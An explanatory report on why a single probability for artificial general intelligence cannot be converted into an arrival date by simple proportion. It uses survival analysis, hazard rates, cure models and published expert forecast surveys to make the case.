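# Why a probability of artificial general intelligence does not convert into a date by simple proportion

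## What a probability and a date each say about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody knows when it will arrive. Forecasters mostly give probabilities, while most of their readers want a date. A common way to get one is to scale the probability in proportion to time. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. A reader divides 20 by five, gets 4% a year, and concludes that the chance will reach 50% after twelve and a half years, in mid-2039, and 100% after 25 years, at the end of 2051.

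This reasoning uses simple proportion, which multiplies the probability by the same factor as the time until the probability reaches 100%. The division is correct, but the forecaster gave no view about 2039 or 2051. The reader has added the odd assumption that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 25 years and cannot arrive later.

Machine parts show how simple proportion goes wrong, because engineers can count how many have failed. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, includes an example about car fuel pumps. About 30% of the pumps fail within five years if they run for 800 hours a year. By simple proportion, 60% would fail within ten years and all of them before the end of year 17. According to the example's lifetime formula, 63% fail within ten years, but about one in nine is still running at the end of year 17.

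### Three questions that sound alike

In a single conversation, people switch between asking whether AGI will ever arrive, whether it will arrive by the end of 2031, and in which year it will arrive. These questions need different kinds of answer.

"Will AGI ever arrive?" is a yes-or-no question, so an unsure forecaster can answer it completely with one probability, say 95%. The same is true of "Will it arrive by the end of 2031?", where the probability in the example is 20%. "In which year will it arrive?" has many possible answers (2027, 2028, 2029 and so on, with no obvious place to stop), and an unsure forecaster has to divide belief among all of them. The complete answer is a probability distribution, a list of years with a probability for each, which a single year can at best summarize.

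Some notation helps. Write T for the arrival date, the unknown year in which AGI first exists. The cumulative probability is then

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of year t. F can only rise or stay level as t moves later, because an AGI that has arrived by 2031 has also arrived by 2032. The chance of arrival between two dates is a subtraction: F(2036) − F(2031) is the chance that AGI comes in one of the years 2032 to 2036. NIST uses the same function for pumps, with the difference that every pump fails in the end, so that F climbs to 100%. AGI may never come, and then F levels off somewhere lower.

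In this notation the forecaster's statement is F(2031) = 20%, which is one point on a curve. "Will AGI ever arrive?" is about the height at which the curve levels off, and "In which year?" is about the whole curve. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of machine-learning researchers, held that an ideal reasoner would answer their "when" questions with the full cumulative curve. A survey can collect only a few points on that curve, either by naming a year and asking for the probability or by naming a probability and asking for the year. Logically, both methods sample the same curve.

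### One forecast, several dates

Here is a full hypothetical forecast from someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. For simplicity, it assumes that AGI will arrive eventually.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Cumulative probability at year's end | Chance that AGI has not come before the year starts | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 2% | 100% | 2.0% |
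| 2028 | 3% | 5% | 98% | 3.1% |
| 2029 | 4% | 9% | 95% | 4.2% |
| 2030 | 5% | 14% | 91% | 5.5% |
| 2031 | 6% | 20% | 86% | 7.0% |
| 2032 | 7% | 27% | 80% | 8.8% |
| 2033 | 6% | 33% | 73% | 8.2% |
| 2034 | 5% | 38% | 67% | 7.5% |
| 2035 | 4% | 42% | 62% | 6.5% |
| 2036 | 3% | 45% | 58% | 5.2% |
| 2037–2061 | 1% each year | 70% by 2061 | 55%, falling to 31% | 1.8%, rising to 3.2% |
| 2062–2101 | 0.5% each year | 90% by 2101 | 30%, falling to 10.5% | 1.7%, rising to 4.8% |
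| 2102–2201 | 0.1% each year | 100% by 2201 | 10%, falling to 0.1% | 1.0%, rising to 100% |

The second column gives the distribution, and the third gives its running total. The last two columns are for the hazard rate, discussed below. Anyone who wants a date from the table has to choose how to derive it.

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2032, with a probability of 7%. The running total at the end of 2032 is only 27%, so this forecaster puts the odds at nearly three to one that AGI will come after 2032.

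The median date is 2041, the year by which the running total reaches 50%. The forecaster therefore considers AGI as likely to arrive by the end of 2041 as after it. But the chance that AGI arrives in 2041 itself is 1%, a seventh of the chance for 2032, so the median date is not a prediction that AGI will arrive in about 2041.

The mean is the sum of each year multiplied by its probability. It comes to 2058, by which time the cumulative probability is 67%. The mean is this late because of the years in the bottom row. They hold only 10% of the probability, but they are about 125 years away on average, so they add twelve and a half years to the mean. If the forecaster spreads that 10% over two centuries instead of one, the mean moves from 2058 to 2063, but the mode and the median stay the same.

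Müller and Bostrom found the same lopsidedness when they averaged experts' answers in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), where respondents could name any year up to 5000. They explained that outliers can lie only on the late side, since there is a limit to how early an answer can be. The same is true of the years within one person's forecast. Worse, the mean is infinite or undefined if the forecaster allows any chance that AGI never comes, as *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short note from April 2026, points out. People who talk of a "two-year timeline" usually have the median in mind.

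An 80% interval gives a range of years instead of a single date. It leaves out roughly the earliest tenth of the probability and the latest tenth. In the table, the running total passes 10% during 2030 and reaches 90% in 2101, so the interval runs from 2030 to 2101. Unlike the single date 2041, this range shows that the forecaster would not be much surprised if AGI arrived in four years, or if it still did not exist 70 years from now.

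So two colleagues could agree on every figure in the table and still appear to disagree by 26 years, if one told a journalist "2032" and the other said "2058". A similar but smaller confusion affected the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group published in January 2026, says that several newspapers compared the group's old mode with newer figures of another kind, either a median or the output of a new model with every setting at its median value. The old mode was 2027. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had been 2028 and was now December 2030. Comparing the two medians gives a delay of about two and a half years. Comparing the old mode with the new median adds roughly another year, which doesn't reflect any change in the forecast.

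The gap between the median, mean and most likely year depends on the tail of late years. Simple proportion has no such tail. It gives each year from 2027 to 2051 an equal chance, so the median and mean are both 2039 and no single year is most likely. Under simple proportion, AGI is certain to arrive by 2051, but the forecaster in the table still gives a 40% chance that it arrives later.

Long tails in a forecast can come from the way progress happens, as well as from a forecaster's caution. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) mathematically models AI that speeds up its own improvement. If progress in the model is perfectly smooth, growth runs away 16.65 months from the start. When progress comes as separate ideas instead, that moment becomes a distribution, which stays tight around 16.65 months if the ideas are many and small. A few large ideas make it wide, with a long stretch of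 late dates, and under the paper's calibration they also raise the chance of arrival within the first year to between 14% and 20%. The paper uses these numbers to illustrate theorems, not to forecast real AI. Still, they show that a single date produced by a formula can be the limiting case of a distribution, and that lumpy progress can make that distribution wide even for someone who knows the model's parameters exactly.

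### The hazard rate

The 3% beside 2036 in the table is a judgement from the end of 2026. It is the chance, seen from there, that AGI will come in 2036. Now imagine New Year's Day 2036 with no AGI yet. The years 2027 to 2035 held 42% of the probability, and AGI came in none of them, so only the remaining 58% is still in play. Of that 58%, the year 2036 holds 3, which is 5.2%. This is the hazard rate for 2036: the chance of arrival in that year, given that AGI has not come before. In symbols,

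h(t) = P(T = t) / (1 − F(t − 1)).

Insurers have long used this idea. According to NIST's handbook, reliability theory developed as a tool to help nineteenth-century marine and life insurers set profitable rates. An insurer pricing a policy on a 70-year-old cares about people who have reached 70, not everyone born in the same year. The hazard is an ordinary probability when time is counted in whole years, but when time is continuous it is a rate at an instant, which the handbook compares to a car's speedometer reading.

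From 2037 to 2061, the yearly chance in the table's second column stays at 1%, while the hazard in the last column rises from 1.8% to 3.2%, because the same 1% is a growing share of the probability that remains. A flat yearly chance always means a rising hazard, and simple proportion assumes a flat yearly chance. Its hazard is 4% in 2027, 5% in 2032, 20% in 2047, 50% in 2050 and 100% in 2051. Anyone who scales "20% in five years" up to certainty is therefore committed, perhaps without noticing, to AGI arriving in 2051 if it has not arrived by the end of 2050. The table's hazard also reaches 100% in 2201, because its probabilities have to add up to 100% by some last year, but this affects only a tenth of a percent of the forecast.

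*Deep Learning for Survival Analysis*, a 2023 review of methods for predicting the time until an event, gives the rule for combining hazards: the chance that the event has still not happened after several periods is the product of (1 − hazard) over those periods. For 2027 to 2031 that is 0.98 × 0.969 × 0.958 × 0.945 × 0.930, or 0.80, which leaves the 20% that the forecaster started from. Adding the five hazards would overstate the probability at nearly 22%. The gap is small here because the hazards are small, and it widens as they grow.

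The rule also works in reverse. *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (2025) defines the hazard in the same way and starts from it, because the other quantities can be calculated from the hazards. A forecaster can likewise judge how likely AGI would be in each year if it had not arrived before then, and use those judgements to calculate the yearly chances, the running total and the median.

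### What counts as AGI

This arithmetic requires T to refer to a definite event. Here, AGI means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, but forecasters define it differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call AGI "a family of related concepts" and use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its dates also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. An AI that meets the expert standard has presumably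 already met the educated-adult standard, so a consistent forecaster working from the same assumptions cannot give the expert version a higher cumulative probability by any year, or an earlier median date.

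## Whether AGI arrives, and when it arrives if it does

The table of yearly chances rests on the assumption that AGI will arrive eventually. A forecaster who doubts this has to leave some probability for "never", and the cleanest way to do so is to split the forecast in two. Let q be the chance that AGI arrives at all, and let G(t) be the chance that it arrives by the end of year t if it ever does. Then

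F(t) = q × G(t).

G climbs to 100%, because it counts only the futures in which AGI comes. F levels off at q.

Suppose the forecaster keeps every figure in the table but now gives AGI a 20% chance of never arriving. The table's running total becomes G, q is 80%, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 drops from 20% to 16%. The median date moves from 2041 to 2054, because F reaches 50% only when G reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. With q at 60%, the median date would be 2088. With q below 50%, there is no median date, because AGI is then more likely than not never to arrive.

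A forecaster can change either q or G without changing the other. One person might be 99% sure that AGI will come but expect it to take 200 years. Another might give it a 50% chance but expect it within ten years if it comes at all. The first is far more confident that AGI will come, but the second gives it a much higher chance of arriving by 2036. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled members of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. BioEdge quotes one reply that addresses whether and when separately: "Centuries most likely. But not never."

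In real forecasts too, the person who is more confident that AGI will arrive this century can expect it later. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) published figures from eight of its members for AI that can pass a hard version of the Turing test, in which judges do their best to tell it from a well-informed human. One member gave a 93% chance of this by 2100, with a median date of 2039, while another gave a 78% chance, with a median date of 2034.

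Medical statisticians use the same formula when some patients never relapse. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) describes a "mixture cure model" in which some patients count as cured and have their relapse date set to infinity, while the others' dates follow an ordinary distribution. *A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates* writes the chance of having had no relapse by time t as 1 − π + π × S(t), where π is the chance that a relapse ever comes and S(t) is the chance that it comes later than t if it does. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of a relapse by time t, π × (1 − S(t)), which is q × G(t) with different symbols.

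The probability that an event ever happens, q, is hard to measure even with thousands of cases. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 cases in which the event always happens eventually, but with a risk that rises and falls in waves. When observation stopped after two to three units of time, a cure model estimated that about 55% of cases would never have the event. When it stopped after six to seven, the estimate was about 25%. The true share was zero, and the estimates were too high because the model treated periods of low risk as evidence that some cases would never have the event. There are no completed cases of AGI to count, so q for AGI has to come from judgement, though each year without AGI gives some reason to lower it.

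### From 80% by 2100 to a median date

Some surveys collect separate estimates of q and G. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on one, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, if it happens.

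The experts' median probability that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80%. Assuming it does, their medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these chances by 80% gives the probability without that assumption. The last column of the table shows the result of applying simple proportion to "80% by 2100", counting from 2026.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance | Simple proportion |
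|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 14% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 26% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 42% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The unconditional chance passes 50% between 2050 and 2065. If it rises evenly between those years, the median date is about 2057. This estimate also uses simple proportion, but only between two known points, so it must fall within those 15 years. Simple proportion over the whole period gives a median of about 2072, because it spreads the 80% evenly over 74 years, while the experts put half of that 80% in the first 24 years. It would also make AGI certain by 2118, which nothing in the experts' answers supports.

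Multiplying the 80% by the 50% may not give the panel's median, because the two figures are medians of separate answers, and the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. For example, three experts might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 60%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it comes, at 50%, 70% and 30%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the experts' unconditional chances of arrival by 2050 are 47.5%, 56% and 18%, with a median of 47.5%. So 2057 is an estimate of the panel's unconditional median, and an exact figure would require each expert's pair of answers.

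The panel's figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not the even chance that a reader would naturally infer from "experts say 2050". The 2050 median is conditional, but that is easy to miss. The institute's own heading for the result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and only the text below it mentions the condition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post on how anyone could grade the forecast "AGI 2027", sets out LEAP's definition carefully but then gives 2050 as the panel's median with no condition. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. That works out to a 40% chance by 2047, so their unconditional median is also later than their conditional one.

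### Why there is no mean date

The mean is less useful than the median because calculating it requires a year for every outcome, and "never" is not a year. Statisticians can treat "never" as infinitely late, which makes the mean infinite if "never" has any probability above zero, or they can leave the arrival date undefined in those futures, which leaves no mean to calculate. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* describes both options.

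Replacing "never" with a very late year does not help, because the mean then depends mostly on a year in which nobody expects AGI to arrive. If a forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance and enters it as the year 3000, changing that entry to 4000 moves the mean 200 years later.

People therefore sometimes report the conditional mean, the average over only those futures in which AGI arrives. It has a definite value, but like LEAP's 2050 it assumes that AGI arrives, and very late years can still make it much later. More often, people report the median and other percentiles, which depend only on the order of the dates. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Those years stay the same however the remaining 25% is split between later dates and "never". The mode also works.

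A forecast also has no year for a given probability if the total chance that AGI ever arrives is lower than that probability. Two of the eight Samotsvety forecasters gave no year for a 90% chance because they put the chance of AGI ever arriving between 80% and 90%. The group's average 90% year, 2164, comes from the other six. Likewise, the questionnaire in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* let respondents tick "never" instead of naming a year. Of the 170 respondents, 28 ticked it at the 90% level and seven at the 50% level. Ticking "never" at the 90% level means that the chance of AGI stays below 90% however long one waits, not that AGI will never come. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, so the mean 90% year of 2183 covers only the respondents who named a year.

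### Events that could prevent AGI

A forecaster who writes "20% never" should be able to say what would happen instead. Of the two Samotsvety forecasters, one named catastrophes from which there is no recovery. The other named existential risks apart from misaligned AI, and noted that these rise as people use more advanced AI, for instance in nuclear command and control. An indefinite ban on development is another possible cause. A catastrophe lowers q only if it comes before AGI, so one that AGI causes doesn't count.

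In medicine, Putter and Andersen argue for replacing the cured share with this kind of list. In their example, 1,406 leukemia patients received bone marrow transplants. During the study, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model estimated that 87% of the patients over 30 would never relapse, against 84% of the younger ones. But the older patients were more likely to die before they could relapse, so the higher figure doesn't mean that they were cured more often. Putter and Andersen would rather estimate the chances of relapse and of death without relapse over time, and derive the chance of never relapsing from those two.

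The same method works for AGI. Suppose that in each year, if neither has happened yet, AGI has a 4% chance of arriving and a rival event has a 1% chance of ruling it out for good. The probability that AGI ever arrives, q, is then 80%. The chance that it has arrived passes 50% in year 20. Among the futures in which AGI arrives, the median arrival is in year 14. If no rival event were possible, the median would be year 17.

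"If AGI arrives" and "if nothing prevents AGI" are different conditions, and their medians here are three years apart. The date is earliest under "if AGI arrives" because a rival event mostly prevents slow arrivals, so quick ones are overrepresented among those that remain. If the rival's yearly chance doubles to 2%, q falls to 67% and the unconditional median moves later, to year 23, but the median among futures with AGI moves earlier, to year 12. A forecaster can combine any q with any G, but a change in the world can move both, and the conditional date can become earlier even as AGI becomes less likely.

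Some rival events only postpone AGI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. That would move G later and could leave q unchanged. A ban counts as "never" only if it lasts; a 30-year ban that a later government repeals is a delay. War can either delay AGI or prevent it. Samotsvety thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly a fifth more likely if there were no Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, so that risk had already lowered the group's average of 31%.

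### Conditions built into the question

Many published dates depend on a condition written into the question. LEAP's "before 2100" excludes futures in which AGI arrives in the 22nd century, as well as those in which it never arrives. If the limit were 2200, experts with the same views would presumably give a higher probability and a later conditional median.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when estimating the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The resulting median of 2047 is therefore an "if nothing prevents it" date, at least as far as disasters go. Before averaging, the researchers also fitted a gamma curve, a standard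 smooth curve for waiting times, to each respondent's three answers. Every gamma curve climbs to 100%, so the fit assumes that HLMI eventually arrives, even for a respondent whose answers had begun to level off.

A group can also be unclear about what its own forecast assumes. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been very clear about whether its dates allowed for a slowdown. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite. In that update, the group adopted the fastest feasible progress as its stated assumption. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, predicted that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The post also calls for an industry-wide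 pause and an international agreement, and so advocates the kind of slowdown that its forecast assumes will not happen. Someone who accepts, say, a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 under that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay arrival past 2027, should put the overall probability at 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

Whether a forecast on the site Metaculus is conditional can depend on which of two very similar questions it answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) cites an August 2022 question titled "Conditional date of Artificial General Intelligence" and quotes it as asking when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. Anthony (2020) had already asked Metaculus users the same thing in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, without "conditional" in the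 title. In late October 2025, the forecast on Anthony's question was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. If someone copies a date and the question's wording but leaves out the title, readers can't tell whether the forecast had a condition.

### Whether "never" deserves any probability

Separating whether AGI arrives from when it arrives would be pointless if "never" were too unlikely to matter, and there is a respectable argument that it is. Doubt about whether machines could ever match people used to be common. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a poll at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College in which 50 of 123 respondents (41%) said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues against this view. He reasons that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws, and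 that people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Such a copy would be human-level AI. Some critics hold that the brain relies on processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build artificial systems that use those processes too.

Someone who also believes that people sooner or later build whatever they can, which El Louadi and Ben Romdhane call "Gabor's Law", will put q very close to 100%. On this view, a physically possible technology needs only time, and there is plenty of it.

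But Chalmers concludes only that there will be human-level AI "absent defeaters", and the defeaters he lists are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He says that considerations internal to AI cannot rule them out. Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers, accepts that AI far beyond human level is likely but calls it "not quite inevitable", because its likelihood depends on how likely the defeaters are. Chalmers's argument also barely constrains the date. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over 50%, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

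If AGI has a constant chance a of arriving each year and a rival event has a constant chance b of ruling it out, the probability q that AGI ever arrives is a / (a + b). The physical possibility of AGI implies at most that a is above zero. With a at 20% and b at 0.1%, q is 99.5%, and "never" hardly matters. With both at 0.1%, q is only 50%, although AGI is equally possible in each case and has unlimited time to arrive. "Never" is negligible when AGI is expected soon, before much else can go wrong. Forecasters can therefore reasonably ignore the difference between conditional and unconditional dates if they expect AGI within a few years, but not if they expect it to take a century.

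In LEAP's figures, the median date is the same whether or not AGI is certain to arrive eventually. The 20% left over after 2100 covers both late arrivals and "never". An expert who is certain that AGI will come, and who puts that entire 20% in the 22nd century, still gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and has a median date of about 2057.

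## Why one probability does not fix a date

Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive eventually and gives it a 20% chance of arriving within five years, but says nothing more. The median date could be six years away or two hundred without contradicting what the forecaster said. Anyone who derives a date from this forecast must assume something about the years after the fifth. Simple proportion makes the strong assumption that each year adds the same probability.

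### The argument behind simple proportion

Written out, the reasoning has two premises:

1. Every year holds the same share of the probability, here 4%.
2. The shares continue until they add up to 100%.

It follows that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 12.5 years and is certain to arrive within 25 years. The argument is valid, so the dates can be wrong only if a premise is false.

The forecaster's 20% does not establish the first premise even for the first five years. The hypothetical forecast at the start of this report also totaled 20% over five years, but it put 2% on 2027 and 6% on 2031. The premise is attractive because it seems fair. Someone with no reason to favor 2033 over 2043 may feel obliged to give both years the same probability, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. Nobody can apply this principle to all future years, though, because there is no last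 one, and equal shares of any size would eventually add up to more than 100%. The list of years therefore has to stop somewhere, and simple proportion chooses the last year using only the forecaster's opinion about the next five. A forecast of 20% makes year 25 the deadline for AGI, while a forecast of 10% would make it year 50.

Indifference also supports a rival rule at least as well. "No year is special" can mean that every year has the same chance as seen from today, which is the first premise. It can also mean that every year has the same chance when it comes, if AGI has not arrived before then, which is a constant hazard rate. Under that rule, the second five years add 20% of the remaining 80%, or 16 points, so the total after ten years is 36% rather than 40%. To reach 40%, simple proportion needs the chance in the second five years to rise to 25% if the first five bring no AGI. The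 chances for the next three five-year periods, again if AGI has not yet arrived, are then 33%, 50% and 100%. A forecaster who expects to say "20% within five years" again in 2031, if there is still no AGI, cannot consistently use simple proportion.

The second premise can fail even where the first holds for a while. If each of the first ten years had a 4% share of the probability and each of the next sixty had 1%, AGI would still be certain to arrive and the early years would be equally likely, but the median would be in year 20. And if AGI may never arrive, the shares add up to less than 100%.

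Together the two premises determine the hazard rate completely. Let time run continuously from the end of 2026. After t years without AGI, simple proportion leaves a fraction (25 − t)/25 of the probability, and it uses this up at 1/25 a year. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

h(t) = 1/(25 − t).

This formula gives the climbing hazard described earlier, which grows without limit as year 25 approaches. Such a hazard suits an event that is guaranteed to happen by a deadline. If a courier has guaranteed to deliver a parcel by noon and it has not come by 11:50, it must come in the next ten minutes. AGI is not guaranteed to arrive by 2051, so this hazard does not suit it.

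### Four other curves through the same point

The curves below all give AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, but they use different hazards to show how much the hazard matters. S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the chance that AGI has not arrived after t years, so every curve has S(5) = 0.8.

Start with a constant hazard. Each further five years multiplies S by 0.8, so

S(t) = 0.8^(t/5).

The median is the time at which S reaches 0.5, which is 5 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or 15.5 years. The cumulative probability reaches 90% after 51.6 years. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same formula to AI agents working on tasks of different lengths and compared the result to the half-life of a radioactive atom. A half-life is the median remaining wait, however long one has already waited. On this curve, if AGI has not arrived by mid-2042, the median wait from then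 is another 15.5 years.

Now let the hazard grow in proportion to time, as it might if research effort keeps expanding. It starts at zero and reaches about 9% a year at year 5 and 18% at year 10. Adding up a hazard of this kind gives a total that grows with the square of time, so

S(t) = 0.8^((t/5)²).

The median is 5 × √(ln 0.5 / ln 0.8), or 8.8 years, and the 90% point comes after 16.1 years.

A forecaster who takes each failure as a sign that the problem is hard might prefer a hazard that falls. One simple choice is h(t) = 1/(20 + t), which is 5% a year at the start, 4% at year 5 and 1% at year 80. This gives

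S(t) = 20/(20 + t),

with a median of 20 years and a 90% point after 180.

Unlike the others, the last curve allows for AGI never arriving. Its hazard matches that of the constant-hazard curve until year 5 and is zero afterwards. This would fit a case where today's methods either succeed soon or never do, and nothing replaces them. S then stays at 0.8 and never falls to 0.5, so there is no median arrival date.

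| Hazard | Chance of no AGI after t years | Chance in years 6–10 if none in years 1–5 | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple proportion, 1/(25 − t) | 1 − t/25 | 25% | 12.5 years | 22.5 years |
| Constant | 0.8^(t/5) | 20% | 15.5 years | 51.6 years |
| Rising in proportion to time | 0.8^((t/5)²) | 49% | 8.8 years | 16.1 years |
| Falling, 1/(20 + t) | 20/(20 + t) | 17% | 20 years | 180 years |
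| Zero after year 5 | 0.8 from year 5 on | 0% | none | none |

The forecaster's statement alone is not enough to choose among these rows. Counted from the end of 2026, the 90% point is early 2043 on the rising curve and the end of 2206 on the falling one. A question based on the third column would narrow the choice: "If there is no AGI by the end of 2031, what chance would you give it in the five years after that?" Simple proportion requires an answer of 25%, so an answer of 10% or 50% would rule it out without any discussion of hazard rates.

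The curves also differ within the first five years. The chance of arrival in the first year is 0.9% on the rising curve and 4.8% on the falling one, although both reach a cumulative 20% in year 5.

Nobody can check which curve is right for AGI, but Ord's paper includes a case where the curves can be compared with data. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had people attempt tasks of various lengths, mostly in software and AI research. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. If the failure rate rose in proportion to task length, nobody would succeed at tasks longer than three hours. A constant hazard would give a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, and a falling curve of the kind in the table, fitted to the same point, would give 11%. The actual rate at 12 hours was more than 20%, which could not have been predicted from the rate at an hour and a half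 alone. Ord suggests that the higher rate may come from combining people of different ability, each with their own constant hazard.

### What the direction of the hazard settles

A forecaster who could never draw a whole curve may still have a view on whether the hazard will rise or fall, and that is enough to limit the median date. A constant hazard puts the median 15.5 years away. If the hazard never falls, the median is no later than that. If the hazard never rises, the median is no earlier than that, or there is no median.

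The proof is short. Let H(t) be the hazard added up from now until year t, so that S(t) = e^(−H(t)). Since S(5) is 0.8, H(5) is 0.223, which averages 4.46% a year over the first five years. If the hazard never falls, it is at least this high at every moment after year 5, so the average over any longer period is also at least 4.46%. Hence for every t from year 5 onwards

H(t) ≥ 0.0446 × t, and so S(t) ≤ 0.8^(t/5).

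The right-hand side is the constant-hazard curve, which falls to 50% at 15.5 years. S is never above that curve, so it has fallen to 50% or lower by then. If the hazard never rises, both inequalities reverse. The same argument works for every later percentile. The 90% point is at most 51.6 years away if the hazard never falls, and at least that far away if it never rises.

In reliability theory, *Conservative Tolerance and Confidence Limits* (Barlow, 1965) gives the general rule for parts whose lifetimes follow no known formula. If a share p of the parts has failed by time ξ, and the failure rate never falls, then F(t), the share that has failed by any later time t, is at least 1 − (1 − p)^(t/ξ). Setting p to 20% and ξ to five years gives the limit above. Barlow calls the bound sharp, meaning that nobody can improve it without assuming more, because a constant failure rate meets it exactly.

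Barlow and Gupta (1964), in *Nonparametric Life Test Sampling Plans*, express the key step through (1 − F(t))^(1/t), the average chance of getting through a year without the event, which never rises over time if the failure rate never falls. In the AGI example, this chance is 0.8^(1/5), or 95.6%, over the first five years, and at 95.6% a year S falls to one half in 15.5 years. Barlow and Proschan (1966), in *Exponential Life Test Procedures when the Distribution has Monotone Failure Rate*, describe a weaker condition, that only the running average of the failure rate must never fall, and the proof needs nothing more. AGI's hazard could therefore dip for a few years, say during a funding slump, and the limit would still hold as long as the average since the start did not fall.

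Barlow and Gupta's medical example also uses 20%. Doctors plan to give cancer patients a new drug for twelve weeks, and they want to keep it if at least 20% of patients respond within six. Assume that the weekly chance of responding never falls for patients who have not yet responded. A drug that reaches 20% at six weeks then reaches at least 1 − 0.8², or 36%, at twelve. If 17 patients take such a drug for twelve weeks, the chance that three or fewer respond is at most 9%, so doctors who drop the drug on that result will seldom lose a useful one. Simple proportion would give 40% at twelve weeks and put the risk of a mistake at about 5%, roughly half the actual maximum.

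If the hazard never falls, the median can be anywhere from just after year 5 to the limit of 15.5 years. For example, a hazard that doubles every two years gives a median of 7.9 years. Simple proportion implies a rising hazard, so its median of 12.5 years also falls within this range, but that date is too early for anyone who thinks the hazard will stay flat or fall.

The rule only partly carries over to groups. *Properties of Probability Distributions with Monotone Hazard Rate*, a 1963 paper in *The Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, shows that averaging curves whose hazards never rise gives another such curve, so if no member of a panel expects the hazard to rise, the hazard of the panel's averaged forecast does not rise either. But averaging forecasts whose hazards never fall can produce a forecast whose hazard does fall. If two forecasters assume constant hazards of 10% and 1% a year,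 the hazard of their average forecast starts at 5.5% and drops to 2.3% by year 20, because more and more of the remaining probability of no AGI comes from the second forecaster.

Many standard curves have a hazard that only rises or only falls. In *Application of Reliability Theory to Insurance*, Straub sorted them for reinsurers who wanted limits on losses they could not calculate exactly. He classes the rising curve above as a Weibull distribution and the falling one as a Pareto distribution. A gamma distribution's hazard can rise or fall, depending on its settings, but cannot do both. The lognormal distribution fits neither class because its hazard rises and then falls, and Straub calls it one of the "regrettable" examples. The 15.5-year limit need not hold for such a curve.

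Forecasts of AGI often have a hazard that rises and falls like this. In the hypothetical forecast that opened the report, the hazard peaks in 2032. The forecast's median comes after 15 years, close to the constant-hazard date, but its 90% point comes after 75 years, compared with 52 under a constant hazard.

### Simple proportion against published forecasts

When forecasters publish probabilities for several dates, readers can test simple proportion directly by scaling up the earliest figure and comparing the result with the later ones.

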